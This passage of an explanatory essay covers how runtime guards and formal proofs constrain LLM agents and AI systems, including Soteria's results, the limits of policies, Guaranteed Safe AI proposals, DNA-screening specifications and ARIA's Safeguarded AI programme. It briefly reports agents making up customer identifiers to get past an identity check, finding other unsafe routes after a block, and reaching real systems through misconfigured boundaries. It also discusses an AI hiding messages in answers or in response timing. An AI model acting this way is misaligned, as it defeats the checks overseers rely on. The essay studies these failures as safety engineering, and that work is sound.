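He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks. These are the results for the most capable one, Claude Opus 4.6:

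| Tasks | Completed without a guard | Completed without a guard or a violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, but its monitor blocks the same violations that the score counts, so the completion rates are more informative. For bookings and orders, the plan helped the agent finish more tasks. For files and documents, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, although most of the tasks it completed without Soteria involved a violation. Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task from about 32 to 80 cents, because the agent writes a new plan after each message from the customer.

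The plan also helps with a requirement that a monitor can't enforce alone. In some tasks, the agent has to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can check that every path through the plan includes this step, and Soteria checks again at the end of the task that no required step is outstanding. Soteria can't force the agent to read the file, but it can detect that the agent is trying to finish too early.

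Two other projects found that guards needn't reduce useful work. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents built on leading commercial models followed the rules in 80.56% of cases without a guard and in all cases with one. With a guard, they also completed more tasks within the rules in nearly every setting. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains one way a guard can help agents complete tasks. Without one, a forbidden action may silently put wrong data into a database and make the task impossible to finish correctly.

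However, agents sometimes try to get around a block, so a policy has to cover the workarounds too. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that made up customer identifiers to get past an identity check, or found another unsafe route after a guard blocked the first.

### What a policy can't cover

A permitted action can still do harm. An agent with permission to edit a program can add a security hole to it, and Tether cannot distinguish this from any other edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by their content.

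Some requirements have no test that a monitor could run. Schneider's automata need a program that decides which arrows each step fits. A program can decide whether a step sends a message, but not whether the message is misleading. "The fund rose 8% last year" may be true and still mislead someone who doesn't know that similar funds rose 20%. Engineers could use a language model to classify each message and block those it labels misleading. They could then prove that the agent never sends a message with that label, but the label may be wrong.

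A policy can also contain mistakes, particularly if a language model wrote it. He and colleagues had a model draft Soteria's rules, then had to correct some and add missing ones. The formula for the airline rule about flights requires an earlier check "on the same reservation". If a draft left out only those words, the agent could check one booking, cancel another and still satisfy the rule. Dafny would accept the plan and the monitor would allow the cancellation.

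Finally, a guard controls only the channels it covers. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule works only if its author finds them all. Tether blocks some channels it can't track, such as memory shared between programs. AWS applies its Cedar rules to tool calls that pass through its gateway, so an agent with another route to the same tool could bypass those rules. One remedy is to give the agent no other route. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a scripting system that does this for the computer it runs on. The scripting language has no built-in access to files or networks, so a script can reach them only through operations that Cedar checks.

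Someone still has to set up the real machines and networks the way the proof assumes. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems because people had misconfigured the boundaries around them.

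## Can harm in the world be specified and proved absent?

A guard can stop an agent from deleting a file because a program can recognise that action, but poisonings and power cuts happen outside the computer. Proving that an AI system won't cause them requires a mathematical description of how its outputs affect the world and which effects count as harm. The two main proposals for doing this date from 2023 and 2024 and share some authors.

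### Machines that act only with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful machines act only with a proof that the action complies with set rules. This extends proof-carrying code from programs to hardware. A graphics processor would run only software that came with a proof of compliance with the processor's rules, and a drone would take off only after its controller had checked a proof that the flight complied with its rules. Further rules, which they call meta-contracts, would govern how people may change these rules, for instance by voting.

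They argue mainly that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. People who don't trust an AI system could therefore still use it, as long as protected machines check its proofs. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the design program would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would also require a proof of safety.

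No attacker can do the impossible, but a proof that something is impossible applies to a mathematical model of a machine. In the usual model of computer memory, a program can change a cell only by writing to it. On many real memory chips, a program can also flip bits in one row of cells by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row, which is called Rowhammer. An attacker can therefore do something that a proof based on the usual model rules out, because the model doesn't describe those chips correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about the hardware too, which would replace assumptions about the chip with assumptions about its physics.

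A specification can also fail to capture what people intended. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who used a stolen password would not violate that specification.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. Each method has three parts:

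- A **world model** describes what would happen as a result of each output the AI system could give.
- A **safety specification** defines which of those results are acceptable. ("Safety" has its everyday meaning here, which is wider than a safety property.)
- A **verifier** produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, a specification can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. "The controller never requests a speed above 50 km/h" needs no model of the road, but "the car never hits a pedestrian" does.

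The evidence can be a proof that no violation ever happens, or an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and probability that human experts have fully checked | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
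| Specification (levels 0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything that humans might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or higher. At level 8, the search can stop at any time and still report how much it hasn't covered. One system can also combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a robot's sensors and a rougher model of the people around it. For people, they suggest listing everything a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do. The specification must then hold in every case.

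*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, lists five obstacles to verifying AI systems. Engineers have to model the system's surroundings, write the specification, model components that learn, find methods that run fast enough, and build systems that are correct from the start. Writing the specification can be easier for a whole system than for one of its components. Nobody can write down which camera images show a pedestrian, but a collision is fairly easy to define, so the specification for a self-driving car can describe the whole car instead of its image classifier. The proof then becomes harder, because it has to combine claims about parts that have no specification of their own.

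The Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities that an international group of AI researchers published in 2025, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. It lists verification as one part of the first area and recommends several layers of defence, so safety wouldn't depend on a proof alone.

### Screening DNA orders

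Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company a text in the letters A, C, G and T. Dalrymple and colleagues include the screening of such orders among their examples. The AI system has to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, accept useful ones, and keep the risk below a fixed limit. There are at least four ways to specify this:

| Specification | What the world model must describe | Where it gets stuck |
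|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine | It blocks all new sequences, and someone has to decide what goes on the list |
| Never make a listed pathogen or a close relative | The machine, and what counts as close | It allows any danger that nobody has listed |
| Never make a viral protein that could help a virus enter human cells | How proteins interact with human cells | Nobody can predict this reliably for every protein, and it omits many toxins |
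| Never make anything that someone could use to cause harm | Biology and the customers | Nobody knows how to write it as a formula |

The first specification is as precise as a rule about deleting files, because a program can compare two texts letter by letter. But a researcher who has just designed a protein needs a sequence that isn't on any list. Even a small protein takes about 300 letters of DNA, which allows about 4 × 10^180 sequences, so no committee could approve all the harmless ones in advance.

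The third specification comes from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the approach. It proposes using a model to predict whether any protein the virus can make and any protein on the surface of human cells could together let the virus in. It argues that if no pair could, the virus couldn't infect people, so nobody has to simulate a whole human body to rule out an infection. This rule is deliberately too strict, and would also forbid some gene therapies, which use viruses to carry genes into cells. To allow useful sequences, the post proposes building up a store of antibodies against the dangerous proteins and refusing only sequences whose proteins no antibody can neutralise. It concedes that all this is beyond current capabilities.

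Abstract interpretation is also deliberately too strict, but we can use the program's semantics to prove that it misses nothing. Nobody has a semantics of the human cell, so someone would have to show by experiment that the model never misses a dangerous pair, and experiments can only sample the pairs. Physical laws can't replace the missing semantics because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from those laws alone.

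The proof also depends on what the model assumes about customers. If the model lets a customer do anything, including combining the DNA with material from elsewhere, the fourth specification fails for a great many ordinary orders, and the verifier has to reject them. If the model assumes that customers are honest, the proof doesn't cover the dishonest customers the screening is meant to catch.

The verifier has the easiest task. The methods used for proofs about monitors can prove that a program compares sequences correctly and that the machine makes nothing the program has rejected. Refusing an order is also nearly always safe, so the guard has a harmless fallback. The difficulty starts with the physical machine. In a detailed 2024 critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect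 or secret back door. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, though users must still trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, so that it could no longer pass as an approved machine.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

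Even a perfect verifier gives a guarantee that holds only if the world model is right. Suppose harm has a probability of at most ε when the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability m. When the model is wrong, the proof gives no information, so harm could be certain. The total risk is therefore

P(harm) ≤ ε · (1 − m) + 1 · m ≤ ε + m.

If ε is 10^−6 and m is 0.01, the limit is about 1%. Lowering ε to 10^−12 with a better proof leaves the limit at about 1%. To guarantee a total risk of one in a million, the developers would need the chance that the model is wrong to be no more than one in a million.

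This is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. If only one wrong model in a thousand leads to harm, the total is about 10^−6 + 0.01 × 0.001, or roughly one in 90,000. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is another assumption that nobody has proved.

The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a small probability at each step. If that probability is at most δ, a system that provably meets its specification according to the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^n. Suppose δ is one in a million and the system takes one step per second:

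| Running time | Steps | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| One day | 86,400 | 92% |
| 11.6 days | 1,000,000 | 37% |

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and requiring new verification before it continues. Renewing approval can help if engineers use each break to compare the model's predictions with what happened. Without that comparison, 24 one-hour approvals carry the same risk as one day-long approval. A monitor can also make the comparison while the system runs, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the predictions don't match what happens.

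### Objections and replies

Dickson's first objection, which resembles Fetzer's, is that a proof can only be about a simplified and uncertain description of the world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their guarantee covered only the code, not the landing itself. A faulty transistor could still have made the computer fail.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be right without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature of 37.2 degrees will usually be a little wrong, but one that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 can be right every time, and that may be all the proof needs. In formal methods, such a model is called a sound over-approximation. The same idea answers another of Dickson's objections, that the model would need impossibly detailed measurements of its starting point.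 Predicting how often an infected person will cough would take such measurements, but ruling out the infection might not.

This reply works where engineers can find a limit that is wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. The post's own example shows how hard that is. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The robot can beat most people, according to the post, but nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from the rubber. Finding such a limit will be much harder for the surface of a cell than for a table-tennis bat.

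Dickson also objected that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't depend on this, because the specification can contain probabilities. This fairly describes what Dalrymple and colleagues wrote. But Dickson was worried about uses where even rare failures matter. A DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen in 1% of attempts offers little reassurance, since an attacker can keep trying.

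In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing library, raised three further objections. The first is that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. His opponents mostly agree. Omohundro replied, in a comment under the published response, that he and Tegmark want a gatekeeper to check a proof about each solution, so nobody has to verify the network. This settles the first objection but makes the other two more important, because the guarantee now depends on what the specification and the world model contain.

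Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that reality is partly unknown. He said a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather people studied the threats directly. He estimated that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro answered that nobody had proposed this. He and Tegmark had assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that a rogue AI system couldn't get the machine to make anything else. This aim is much more realistic, but it is narrower than the one in their 2023 paper, where the design program would accept only designs provably safe for humans, so Hatfield-Dodds had read the paper correctly. Omohundro also argued that engineers don't need to understand the whole world, because they can choose designs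 simple enough to analyse. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that keep their circuits within well-understood limits. This works for the machine, which people design, but not for the organisms it could harm, which evolved without such rules.

The third objection concerns "tool AI", which answers questions but doesn't act. Tegmark and others hope that people could solve their problems with such tools and not need AI agents. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-written or generated programs can compete with machine learning at what it does best. It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro accepted that people could do this, and saw it as a reason to protect the rest of the world's infrastructure. He thought control would be simpler if dangerous systems needed huge data centres, which governments can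 regulate, but worried that models small enough for a phone might soon do harm. His reply makes the plan depend on protecting every machine that a dangerous agent could use.

A capable AI system might also hide a harmful message in an answer that passes every check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests proving that the correct answer is unique, as with the quotient and remainder of a division. The system can then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits, and many useful tasks, such as designing a protein, have an enormous number of acceptable answers. Another commenter pointed out that a system could also encode a message in how long it takes to answer.

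The post recommends the method for fields that people understand well and where small causes don't have large, chaotic effects, such as power grids and supply chains. It doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complained in the comments that this makes the case for the method inconsistent, because supporters point to closed, well-understood fields to argue that it is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. The post's best answer is that work in some closed fields would also reduce those dangers. Secure software, for example, would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to other computers or for a hostile state to steal one.

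Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that monitoring a running system is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on a condition, the monitor tests that condition and can reveal a wrong model before someone gets hurt. Finally, Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project and called the existing plans "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

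### The Safeguarded AI programme

Many of those projects belonged to a programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme was to build tools for world models and proofs, train an AI system to use them as a gatekeeper, and test the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Its success was meant to persuade governments that powerful AI should reach the public only through such gatekeepers.

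Much of this plan has changed. ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part, but cancelled the award in late 2025 and put the money into the tools instead. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director explained that many of the necessary capabilities would probably soon exist anyway. ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for applications that involve physical systems, and moved the focus to cybersecurity.

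Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. She now wants to make society more resilient by verifying important software and hardware, and hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve. She cites an American programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood repeated attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

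ARIA allowed the physical projects it had already funded to finish. One studies how medicines get from factories to patients. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chain and chose the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. These are useful first steps, but not yet the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, in which an AI system acts in the physical world under a proved limit on harm. The programme ends in 2027.

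The revised plan also considers how to specify harm. One option is to limit how much the system raises the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Under this rule, an AI system that manages a power grid wouldn't violate its specification just because a storm cut the power. But the world model would have to predict two futures, and nobody could directly check its prediction of the one that didn't happen.

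### What the AI-written proofs of 2026 change

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, and the easily produced proofs of 2026 confirm this. But he doubted that AI would help enough with models and specifications before AI systems became too dangerous for the help to matter.

The Signal project is more relevant to the disagreement because its agents also wrote a model, the semantics of an Arm processor and of a Linux process. This supports the prediction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI would soon help with formal modelling. However, engineers designed the processor and published a description of it, and anyone can compare the model with a real chip. Biologists have no such description of a human cell to give the agents.

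The same project suggests that engineers can verify at least some old software without replacing it. Nobody had designed Signal's code for such a proof, and CryptoProver verified an existing library without changing the code that runs. This weakens Omohundro's assumption that engineers must design systems for verification from the start, but it helps his plan, because he expected a dangerous period while they replaced the old systems.

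For DNA screening, the first two specifications have become much more practical. A company could probably have its comparison program verified at a modest cost. The proof would lower ε, the risk that remains when the model is right, but not m, which depends on whether the list contains the right sequences and whether the machine executes the program correctly.

Hatfield-Dodds didn't believe that anyone could build a model of the outside world that is both certain to cover reality and precise enough to prove something useful about harm to people. The large proofs of 2026 are not evidence for or against his view, because none of them includes a model of people or other living things.

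They also leave open who would have to use such systems. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs worldwide standards that require every maker of powerful hardware to check proofs. If one DNA company refuses an order, the customer can still try another that doesn't screen, and an AI system that one data centre rejects may run in another.
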